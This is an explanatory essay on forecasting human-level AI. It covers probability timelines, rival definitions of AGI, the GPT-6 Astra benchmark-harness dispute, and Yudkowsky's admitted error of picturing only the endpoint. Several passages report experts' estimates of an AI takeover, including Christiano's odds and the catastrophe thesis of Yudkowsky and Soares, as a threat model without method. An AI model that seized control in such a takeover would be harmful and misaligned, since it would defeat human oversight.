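# Predicting when human-level AI will arrive, and the forecasting mistake Eliezer Yudkowsky found in his own record

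## What it means to predict the date of human-level AI

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do the intellectual work people do about as well as they do it. It is also commonly called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and writers define both terms in several competing ways. To predict when it will arrive, a forecaster picks a stated level of ability, the threshold, and estimates when an AI system will first cross it. People in the field call this estimate a timeline. AI companies use timelines to judge how long they have for safety research, governments use them to decide how soon they need new laws, and individuals use them to choose careers. Timelines vary widely, and in November 2026 alone, well-informed people gave dates from 2027 to 2040.

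A timeline predicts when something will happen, which is easy to confuse with whether it will happen and how. The owner of a fifteen-year-old refrigerator can be sure that it will break down some day, but she doesn't know whether that will be next month or eight years from now. She also doesn't know whether the compressor will seize, the coolant will leak, or the thermostat will fail. She shouldn't conclude that the refrigerator will last another decade just because she can't predict the date.

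The answers to the three questions affect each other. If a refrigerator's compressor starts to knock, the owner learns something about the path to a breakdown and has reason to expect it sooner. If she buys a new refrigerator first, the breakdown never comes, however good her estimate was. She also has to decide what counts as a breakdown, because the freezer can fail while the rest of the machine keeps milk cold.

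### A probability for each date

Someone who does not know when a thing will happen can still put that uncertainty into numbers. The usual way is to give, for each year, the probability that the event has happened by then. If T is the year in which AI crosses the threshold, the forecast is a function

F(t) = P(T ≤ t),

the probability of a crossing by the end of year t. F never falls as t gets later. It need not reach 100% either, because a forecaster may keep some probability for "never". The year in which F reaches 50% is the median date, by which the forecaster thinks the crossing is as likely as not to have happened.

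Suppose that two invented forecasters, Anna and Ben, write down their views at the end of 2026:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2028 | 2036 | 2070 |
| Ben | 2033 | 2036 | 2040 |

Anna and Ben both have a median forecast of 2036 for human-level AI, but reporting only the medians would hide how much they disagree. Anna thinks there is a one in ten chance that it arrives within two years, which is reason enough to start preparing now, while Ben almost rules that out. Ben also gives only a one in ten chance that it still won't have arrived by the start of 2041, whereas Anna gives that nearly even odds.

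The median also need not be the most likely year. Anna puts 40 percentage points on the eight years from 2029 to 2036, or five points a year, and another 40 on the next 34 years, or little more than one point a year. Unless her curve has a strange spike, her single most likely year (the mode) falls before 2036. Her median will also move as years pass without a crossing, even if she learns nothing else. Suppose 2028 passes without one. The 10 points she had put on the years through 2028 are gone, leaving 90. Half of 90 is 45, so her new median is where the old curve reached 55%. If she spreads the later points evenly, that is about 2040, so her median moves four years later without her having made a mistake.

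Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gives such a forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. In his most likely scenario, though, AGI arrives in 2031, three years before his median. His reasons for early and late dates are largely claims about how AI will develop. AGI could come early if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors (recursive self-improvement). It could come late if a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 slows progress, or if AI cannot keep learning and remembering as a worker does. He does not know how fast recursive self-improvement would go, and doubts that anyone else does. All his dates assume no nuclear war or international pause on AI research.

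Readers who confuse modes with medians can think a forecaster has changed their mind when they haven't. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI passes the human level in mid-2027. Alexander, who helped with the writing, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year, that his median was already 2028, and that other members of the team had later medians. Alexander thought there was only about a 20% chance that events would move as fast as the scenario. The team later published new medians. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a post by the team correcting misunderstandings, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Independent overstated the shift by comparing the old most likely year with a new median.

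Some of the shift was real, and it went both ways. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's earlier model had. A few months afterwards, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. (The team counts that milestone as reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.) A swing of this size within a year is awkward for anyone who took the median as a prediction, but less so for someone who saw the whole spread, since both dates were well inside it.

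### Hard calls and easy calls

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a self-taught American AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. For most of the time since, he has argued that AI smarter than people would be a catastrophe by default. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for the claim in its title.

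Yudkowsky and Soares titled their introduction *Hard Calls and Easy Calls*, after the distinction between things a person can predict with confidence and things nobody can. They consider it an easy call that AI smarter than humans, if anyone builds it, will kill everyone. They consider the date a hard call and decline to predict it. Because their thesis is conditional, a reader could accept it and still have no opinion on whether such AI will exist by 2030.

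Yudkowsky and Soares use the physicist Leo Szilard as an example in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Szilard was the first person to predict nuclear chain reactions correctly, and in 1939 he wrote to warn the United States about nuclear weapons. He could not have said that the first one would be ready to test in six years, though that would have been useful. They conclude that not knowing when AI is coming is different from knowing that it is far off. It may take another ten years, they write, or a breakthrough may come tomorrow. On this argument, governments that insist on a date before they act will never act in time.

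Yudkowsky answered similarly in a May 2026 interview, saying that AI might start building better AI in three years, next year or this year.

Szilard's story shows that a person can be right that something will happen without knowing when. It doesn't support the claim that Yudkowsky and Soares are right about what will happen, and people who share many of their worries disagree with them on this. Alexander puts at 20% the chance that the first AIs humans couldn't stop would want to eliminate humanity, given companies' current safety efforts. He thinks the outcome, like the timing, is hard to predict.

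It is very plausible that nobody can name the year human-level AI will arrive, but it doesn't follow that nobody can give odds. Without odds, a government could not choose between a plan for the next three years and a plan for the next thirty. And no later event could count against a forecast of "maybe ten years, maybe tomorrow". Other people can plan around even rough probabilities, like the ones Anna wrote down, and can check them against what happens.

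### How far apart the forecasts stood in November 2026

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that made ChatGPT possible, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) published on 16 November 2026, he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if the current trajectory continues and developers do not slow down. He meant AI systems that are much better than humans at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling. He put the risk of an AI takeover during that year closer to 10% than to 1%.

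In public lectures in Toronto the same month, which Christiano and Wiblin (2026) released as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he spoke of a "high risk" of takeover within three years but told the audience that he had no quantitative model behind it. He also knew of no reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases from which to estimate a frequency, so any figure was someone's subjective opinion. The near end of his range varied between lectures. In the first he saw meaningful risk within six to twelve months, while BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he said six to eighteen months in the second.

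He had been moved by how well AI systems had begun to do at research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and by a 5 November report from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there, judged by scores on well-specified tests, was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping with the work. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the figure. OpenAI then released richer data of its own and found only a small speed-up on a similar metric. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* used OpenAI and Google data to argue that the tasks AI can handle in real work are far shorter than the popular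 benchmark charts imply. Mother Jones described the idea of a government falling to AI within six months as an outlier, even among people who fear AI takeover.

Others who had read the same reports gave different forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), posted on 18 November, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the field closely, wrote that an AI able to take over AI research by itself was a little less likely than not to arrive in 2027. He also warned against plans that work only if the decisive events come in 2027, because with exponential growth a small change in the rate of acceleration can move the date a long way. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel himself expected superintelligence by 2030.

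Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave very different forecasts in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) on 27 November. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI companies would fully automate AI research in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation was 2040.

Erdil attributed most of the gap to a disagreement about how likely a software-only singularity is. In this scenario, the stock of computer chips is fixed and data roughly so, but better AIs find ways to get more out of both, which yields still better AIs, and the loop continues long enough to fit about ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance of happening within three years because he thought the evidence was too thin to justify a higher estimate. Kokotajlo gave it over 50%. Judging whose date is better therefore requires asking whether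 research can keep accelerating when the supply of chips does not, which their median dates don't help answer.

The forecasts of 2027 and 2040 are closer than the dates make them look, partly because they use different thresholds. Automating AI research is a narrower feat than automating work in general. The two men's estimates of the chance of an intelligence explosion in the next three years, which can be compared directly, differ by a factor of perhaps three or four. Patel reports that neither considered this a huge difference, and that both thought even the lower estimate was high enough to call for a serious plan.

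Christiano's record is a reason to pay attention to the path to human-level AI. In a part of the interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Christiano said he was happy with many of his old predictions about AI, and that his most obvious error was expecting everything to move more slowly than it did. In April 2023, Yudkowsky described a different error in his own forecasting. He had pictured the endpoint, an AI with every ability, and had thought too little about the long period in which AI has some abilities and lacks others.

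## Deciding what counts as human-level AI

Kokotajlo's and Erdil's dates were hard to compare partly because the two men were predicting different events. Suppose a stranger finds Anna's forecast in 2036, the year by which she gave human-level AI even odds of arriving, and wants to know whether it has arrived. The stranger can't ask her what she meant, so before she gives any dates, Anna needs to write down a threshold that someone else could later judge crossed or not. Most forecasters list tests an AI must pass, name a share of human work it must be able to do, or compare it with a person one mental ability at a time.

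### Lists of tests

The best-known lists are on Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public. One of its founders, Anthony Aguirre (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for the date when someone would publicly announce a single AI system able to do all of these things:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, at the level that would have won the silver medal of a contest called the Loebner Prize
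- score 90% or more on a hard set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences where the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play

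Metaculus first titled the question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The site later added "weakly general" to the title, so the tests it used to define AGI in 2020 now define only a weaker form of it.

A second Metaculus question, on the "first general AI system", has harder tests. Manifold, a betting site that uses play money, copied its rules in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Again a single system has to do everything:

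- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions meant to unmask it
- control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions
- answer at least 75% of exam questions correctly in every one of 57 subjects, and 90% on average
- solve 90% of a set of job-interview programming problems at the first attempt

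The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system, when its developers credibly state that it meets the criteria, or when the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote that it does.

Neither question had resolved by 26 July 2026, when Metaculus's list of questions on AGI still showed forecasts for both. The median dates have moved like this since early 2025:

| Forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
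|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, February 2025 | 21 October 2027 | 31 July 2032 |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | August 2032 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |

The weak date slipped by ten months while AI was improving quickly, but the passage of time alone could explain the delay, without any loss of confidence among forecasters. In August 2025 the median on Metaculus was 19 April 2027, with a quarter of the probability before 9 January 2026 and another quarter after 5 June 2030. No crossing had happened by 9 January, so the first quarter disappeared, as Anna's early points did. That moves the median halfway through the remaining 75 points, where the old curve reached 62.5%. If forecasters had spread their later points evenly, that would be about November 2028, a little later than the date they gave in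 July.

The weak question is still open, even though OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's newest model helped prove new results about prime numbers. Some of Aguirre's conditions have little to do with how able an AI is. SAT exams are all over the internet, so few companies could show that a model had trained on fewer than ten. The Loebner Prize last ran in 2019. Someone also has to test a model on Montezuma's Revenge under the right rules. The weak date is probably in part a guess about whether anyone will bother to run the tests.

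Much of the four-year gap between the two questions probably comes from the model car test. An AI that could do every desk job might still fail it because it lacked good robot hands. Forecasters should include the test if they care about factory work, but not if they only care about intellectual work.

### Shares of human work

Alexander's threshold, AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, is closer to what most people want to know about. It is also much harder to judge, because nobody can grade an accountant's job like an exam. If no firm has let an AI try the job, an outsider has little evidence of whether the AI could do it.

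The stranger could wait until AI systems are actually doing the jobs and then look at employment statistics, but this changes the date a great deal. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimates the time between AI that meets his threshold and AI that actually does at least half of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance that it is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. Companies have to fit the AI into their systems, and regulators have to allow it. He notes that personal computers took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after they became invaluable for them, although an AI might do much of its own installation. Two people could therefore agree about everything that will happen and give dates ten years apart, because one means "can do" and the other means "does". (Surveys have a related problem, in that experts give much later dates when asked about occupations than when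 asked about tasks.)

Some definitions of human-level AI use money, which is easier to count than jobs. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, when an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang answered, according to Fortune (2026). He added that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable. Few AI researchers accept this definition, because building one successful company might not need most of what people can do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to profit thresholds in general. A product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

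### Profiles of abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues instead compare AI with a person. To count as AGI, a system needs at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of an adult with a good education. Their more than thirty authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the field's best-known critics. They took ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of the human mind that psychologists drew from about a century of test results. Each ability is worth ten points, and a system with all 100 is AGI. They graded two OpenAI models:

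| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding typos, following a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Putting nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
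| Long-term memory storage | Recalling what a user said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spotting what is wrong in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, judging pitch | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Adding up scores works tolerably well for people, since someone who is good at one of these things tends to be good at the others. GPT-5's abilities are more uneven than any healthy person's. An employee with its profile would get full marks in calculus but forget by the next morning who had hired her. Its total of 57 therefore doesn't mean that it is a little more than halfway to matching a person.

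Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score a total of 90 while scoring zero on memory storage, and that this "amnesia" would cripple it. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system unable to retain new information should count as generally intelligent, however many points it earns for speed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticises the plain average and proposes a measure that accounts for how evenly a system performs.

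A different formula doesn't fully solve the problem. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, penalises uneven scores. GPT-5's plain average is 57%, but its geometric mean is zero because one of the scores is zero. If OpenAI raised the model's memory storage score from zero to one out of ten, the plain average would rise to 58% and the geometric mean to about 49%. A forecaster using the plain average would see little progress, while one using the geometric mean would think that AI had covered half the distance to AGI from that one change.

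Companies also work around the gaps. A programmer can paste an entire codebase into a model's working memory, so the model doesn't need to remember it from an earlier session. A model that invents facts can look them up with a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they make AI look more general than it is. Pasting everything in is expensive, and it fails on work that accumulates over weeks. But human accountants also keep notebooks and search the internet, and nobody considers them less capable for it. Whoever sets the threshold for human-level AI has to decide how much of this help to allow.

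### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Three days later, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, posted that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). Much of the excitement was about ARC-AGI-3, a test on which OpenAI reported a score of 99.9%.

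ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that built the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and says people can solve all of them.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software around a model that controls what it can remember and which tools it can use. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness, where it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which used OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations so that it could keep using earlier work. Even with its reasoning effort set to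 "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, far above its best result in the Standard harness.

OpenAI had argued for these features before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. The argument is reasonable, since a person playing the game remembers what she was thinking a minute ago. It is also reasonable for ARC Prize to want the same simple set-up for every company's models, which it believes a future AGI should be able to use to solve the games. The foundation now reports both scores.

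The comparison with older models was less defensible. OpenAI's launch table compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still an enormous jump. TNW also reports that Nvidia built a harness in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level. If Anna had chosen "AI matches people on ARC-AGI-3" as her threshold, she would have had to choose a harness before she could say whether Astra had crossed it.

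ARC Prize would not have called Astra AGI based on either score. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra was efficient, and in the adapter it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. But the games have fixed rules and goals, and ARC Prize had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the test measures one part of intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

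OpenAI's own results show how uneven Astra is. The model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which consists of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, it scored 61.2 against Sol's 60.9. The jump on ARC-AGI-3 is not visible in that total.

Marcus answered Huang within hours. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, he wrote that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". In an earlier post, quoted in gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus had called the model "pretty impressive". But Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports his estimate that it might meet one or two of ten criteria he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher.

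Those criteria come from a bet between Marcus and Brundage. If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity; otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus helped write *A Definition of AGI* and then argued from this harder list. The charge seems fair, since the bet includes writing Pulitzer-calibre books and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, which very few well-educated adults can do. Huang moved his goalposts too. In March he accepted a test about a billion-dollar company, but Fortune (2026) notes that he didn't mention it in September.

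Marcus's bet does at least have a number, a deadline and a panel of judges, so someone will be able to say who won.

### What to write down

A forecaster who wants to avoid an argument like this one should settle five things before giving a date.

1. Which tasks must the AI do? The list should say whether physical work counts, whether a single system has to do everything, and who will choose the problems. If the exact problems are public, companies can train on them.

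2. How often must it succeed? An AI that finishes half its tasks may be useful to a programmer who checks the results, and useless for flying a plane, so METR publishes separate figures for 50% and 80% success. A minimum for every ability also matters. The second Metaculus question requires 75% in each exam subject as well as 90% on average, so brilliance at mathematics can't make up for ignorance of law.

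3. How much may it cost? Astra's ARC-AGI-3 runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. AI that can do a job at any price will come no later than AI that does it for less than a worker's wage, and perhaps years earlier.

4. What help may it have? The forecaster should say which harness and tools are allowed, whether the AI can keep notes, and whether a person may correct it halfway through.

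5. Who decides? Developers have a stake in the answer, and TNW reports that five of the scores in OpenAI's launch post changed after publication. An independent panel is better, provided that the forecaster names it, or says how to pick it, in advance.

Anna might write that a single AI system crosses her threshold when it completes at least 80% of 500 secret week-long office tasks, and at least 60% in each of 20 occupations. The AI gets the same instructions, files and software as a new employee, works without human corrections, and costs no more than the employee's wages. The graders don't know whether a person or an AI did the work. This test leaves out much of what people mean by human-level AI, including any job that takes longer than a week to learn, but the stranger in 2036 could run it.

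## The mistake Yudkowsky found in his own forecasts

Anna's test covers 20 occupations. AI might pass in eight of them one year and in eighteen a few years later, then keep failing in the last two for a decade. The answer to her question would still be "not yet" throughout, even though the world would already have changed a great deal. Yudkowsky said in April 2023 that he had thought too little about years like these. Whether he was right about his own mistake depends partly on his earlier predictions.

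### Early dates and a narrow human range

Yudkowsky was once willing to name dates. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he explained how programmers might build a "seed AI", a program that would improve itself until it was smarter than people. He called the creation of such an intelligence the singularity. He wanted the project to finish by 2010, preferably by 2005, but said these were targets, not projections.

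Yudkowsky made the projection on 15 October 2001 in *Re: Posthuman Politics* (2001), a message to an online mailing list. His probability curve peaked between 2008 and 2010 and fell below 5% at 2005 and 2020. He assumed that there would be no nuclear war or violent revolt against technology, and that his own institute would be working on the problem. The next day he wrote that the years from 2005 to 2020 covered nine-tenths of the probability, and that he would extend the range to 2025 if nobody organised an effort to build the AI. He called a singularity in 2050 "absurd" and not worth planning for, and added, "If I'm wrong, I'm wrong." Three months later, in *Re: When Singularity?* (2002), he kept the range of 2005 to 2020 and thought 2008 to 2015 was the more likely part of it.

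Unlike "maybe ten years, maybe tomorrow", this forecast could be proved wrong, and it was, since both 2020 and 2025 passed without a singularity. One miss doesn't prove much about someone who gives 90% ranges, because one in ten should miss. His confidence about the late end is harder to excuse. In November 2026 Erdil's median for the full automation of AI research was still 2040, only ten years short of the date Yudkowsky had called absurd.

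Yudkowsky was 22 when he wrote those messages, and he later disavowed his work from before 2003. But Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, found similar confidence in later writing. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), he writes that Yudkowsky seems to have thought as late as 2005 that a handful of brilliant people at his institute could build AGI. Yudkowsky had described himself as "quantitative and probabilistic" in the 2001 message, but by 2023 he had stopped giving dates. He told Patel that he had refused for many years to put probabilities on timelines, because trying made him stupider every time.

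A picture Yudkowsky published on his blog in 2008 shows more about how he imagined the approach to human-level AI. He thought most people imagine a scale of intelligence that runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. He drew a longer line that starts with a mouse, followed by a chimpanzee. The village idiot and Einstein are almost together on this line because their brains have nearly the same design, and there is plenty of room to the right of Einstein.

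Suppose AI moves along the line at a steady speed and takes 50 years to reach the village idiot. If the distance from there to Einstein is a fiftieth as great, AI will cover it in one year. People would see 50 years of machines that seemed stupid, then one year of machines that seemed human, and then machines far beyond them. If AI speeds up along the way, that one year could shrink to weeks.

In a written conversation in late 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had made any predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before AGI (transcript in Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021). Yudkowsky couldn't think of any. He added that, on his model of the future, he would expect to be able to predict such things only rarely.

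Yudkowsky conceded that the range from village idiot to Einstein was "a little broader" than he used to think. He changed his mind because DeepMind's programs had needed a couple of years to get from playing the board game Go at a professional level to beating everyone. He also regretted the phrase "village idiot", since it suggests a general intelligence with some parts damaged. But he still thought it would be "quite weird" to live for long with AIs that could hold humanlike conversations and run their own corporations but were poor at science.

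Ngo instead expected AI to do better scientific research than people of low intelligence before anyone built AGI. Such people already have general intelligence, in Yudkowsky's view, and their brains work much like Einstein's. It would therefore be a strange coincidence if the limits of narrower AI fell in the small gap between their abilities and Einstein's. Yudkowsky replied that he suspected the limits lay below both. Ngo called this a strong prediction.

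Five years later, Ngo's side of that exchange looks better, at least to anyone who agrees with ARC Prize that GPT-6 Astra isn't AGI. Astra helped to prove new mathematical results, which very few people could do, but scored less than half marks on a test of ordinary professional work. Yudkowsky found the idea of a capable executive who was bad at science weird, and companies have so far built something closer to the reverse.

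### The failure review of April 2023

Patel recorded his interview with Yudkowsky about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. He asked whether large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could lead to AGI. Yudkowsky said that he didn't know. He had not expected "stack more layers", his name for building the same sort of neural network ever larger, to get as far as GPT-4. OpenAI had kept the design secret, so he couldn't be sure that it had only stacked more layers. Either way, he was no longer willing to say that GPT-6 wouldn't end the world. (GPT-6 Astra came out some three and a half years later, and the world is still here.)

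Patel then asked Yudkowsky whether this made him expect a slower and more incremental rise. Yudkowsky said he now thought it "a bit more" likely that AI would stay near the human level for a while, and that strange things would happen as a result. He then considered whether his mistake had been a predictable kind, and decided that to some extent it had.

He began by reasoning that unless AI gained all its abilities at once, there had to be a time when it had some and lacked others. He then argued that people can easily imagine a mind with every ability but find it much harder to imagine one with only some. He didn't explain why, but one reason may be the number of possibilities. Ten abilities can be present or absent in 1,024 combinations, and 1,022 of them include some abilities but not all. Nobody in 2008 could have known which of these AI would pass through.

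So he pictured the complete set and did not think enough about the partial ones. This is endpoint-focused visualisation, which means imagining the final state in detail while giving little thought to the stages that lead to it. The partial stage then arrived, with language models more "uncannily semi-human" than he could fairly have predicted in 2012. GPT-4 was staying in a strange region near human ability for longer than he had pictured.

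That last remark is odd, because GPT-4 had been public for only two weeks. He may also have been counting its predecessors, or the months when OpenAI tested it privately. If he meant GPT-4 alone, he must once have expected that stage to be very short.

He finished with a sentence that is hard to interpret. He said that part of the reason was how incredibly hard it is to visualise or predict in advance "when it will happen, which is, in retrospect, a bias". Taken literally, this calls a difficulty a bias, which doesn't make sense, because a task can be hard without pushing anyone's guesses in one direction. By "it" he may have meant the arrival of superintelligence. On that reading, he couldn't tell when it would arrive, so he treated it as if it could come right after the first human-like systems and left no time in between. He may instead have meant the partial stage. In that case, the bias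 was that he left this stage out of his picture because he couldn't work out when AI would have which abilities.

The third reading fits best. Yudkowsky had just said that the endpoint was easier to visualise and that his visualisations had neglected the stage before it, and on this reading the sentence repeats that explanation. This reading also describes a real bias, since leaving out a stage because it is hard to picture always makes the imagined path too short. The second reading is possible and would lead to much the same error.

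Patel asked how all this had changed Yudkowsky's model of intelligence itself. "Very little," Yudkowsky said. He had found a gap in his old forecasts but had no new estimate to fill it. When Patel asked a few minutes later how long AI would stay at roughly human level before something crazy happened, he shrugged.

### How long a partial stage can last

An invented example shows how much skipping the middle can hurt a forecast. Suppose that human-level AI consists of ten abilities and that researchers work on all ten at once. The wait for each ability is random, independent of the other waits, and averages ten years. The waits follow an exponential distribution, which means that an ability that hasn't arrived yet always has the same chance of arriving in the coming year, however long people have been waiting.

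While *k* abilities are missing, any one of them may come next, so the average wait for the next arrival is 10/*k* years. The first ability therefore takes 10/10, or one year. The second takes another 10/9 years, or about 1.1. The waits get longer as fewer abilities remain, and the last one takes ten years by itself. The average time until AI has the whole set is

10 × (1/10 + 1/9 + 1/8 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 29.3 years.

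| Abilities AI has | Average years since the start | Average wait for the next ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 14.3 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 19.3 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 29.3 | |

For about 28 of the 29 years, AI has some but not all of the ten abilities. For 15 of those years it has eight or nine of them. A government that planned only for "no AI" and "human-level AI" would have no plan for almost the whole period.

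Expecting the abilities to arrive together also makes the predicted date wrong. Someone who considered them one at a time would say that each was about ten years away. If she then pictured them arriving as a package, she would expect human-level AI in ten years, which is 19 years too early, even though she was right about each ability.

Real abilities are not independent, however, because a larger model or a better training method tends to improve many at once. Suppose that each ability can arrive in two ways. Researchers may find it separately, after an average wait of 20 years, or a single breakthrough may deliver everything still missing, also after an average wait of 20 years. The average wait for any one ability is still ten years, because there are now two chances of getting it. But the first ability now takes about 1.8 years and the last about 18, so the partial stage shrinks from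 28 years to about 16.

If every ability depended on the same breakthrough, there would be no partial stage, and a forecaster could safely picture only the endpoint. The stage would also be shorter if partly capable AI sped up the research. If AI with eight abilities made research five times faster in the first version of the example, the last 15 years would shrink to three, and the partial stage would again last about 16 years.

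The numbers are made up, but the choice between these versions is close to what Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about. He believed that much of intelligence has a common core, and that an AI with that core would soon improve itself. Anyone who believes both will expect the partial stage to be short, however carefully they picture it.

### How long AI has taken to cross the human range

AI Impacts, a research project that gathers evidence for AI forecasts, measured how long programs took to go from the level of a human beginner to surpassing the best humans. They took about 50 years in chess, nearly 40 in draughts, and more than 30 in Go. On one standard image recognition test, however, programs went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in about three years.

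Progress in board games fits badly with Yudkowsky's picture, in which the village idiot and Einstein are very close on the scale of intelligence and AI spends almost no time in the human range. Programmers had a machine that could play chess like a beginner within a few years of starting work, but chess programs then stayed in the human range for about half a century.

He could answer that those decades were due more to slow computers and poor methods than to the width of the human range. When he told Ngo that Go had taken a couple of years, he was counting from professional level, with an algorithm that improved when DeepMind gave it more computing power. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, only five months later. For a forecaster, the long figure applies while researchers are still looking for a method that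 scales, and the short one applies once they have it. People disagree about which figure to use for general AI because they disagree about whether language models are that method.

The time AI takes to cross the human range on one task is also different from the length of the partial stage in the ten-ability example, which lasts from the first ability to the last. AI could cross the human range on each task within a year, and decades could still pass between the first crossing and the last.

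General models since GPT-4 have shown both patterns. Hendrycks and colleagues graded GPT-5 much higher than GPT-4 in mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning, but gave both models zero for long-term memory storage. By November 2026, the stage had lasted three years and eight months, counting from GPT-4's release, and few researchers would say it was over.

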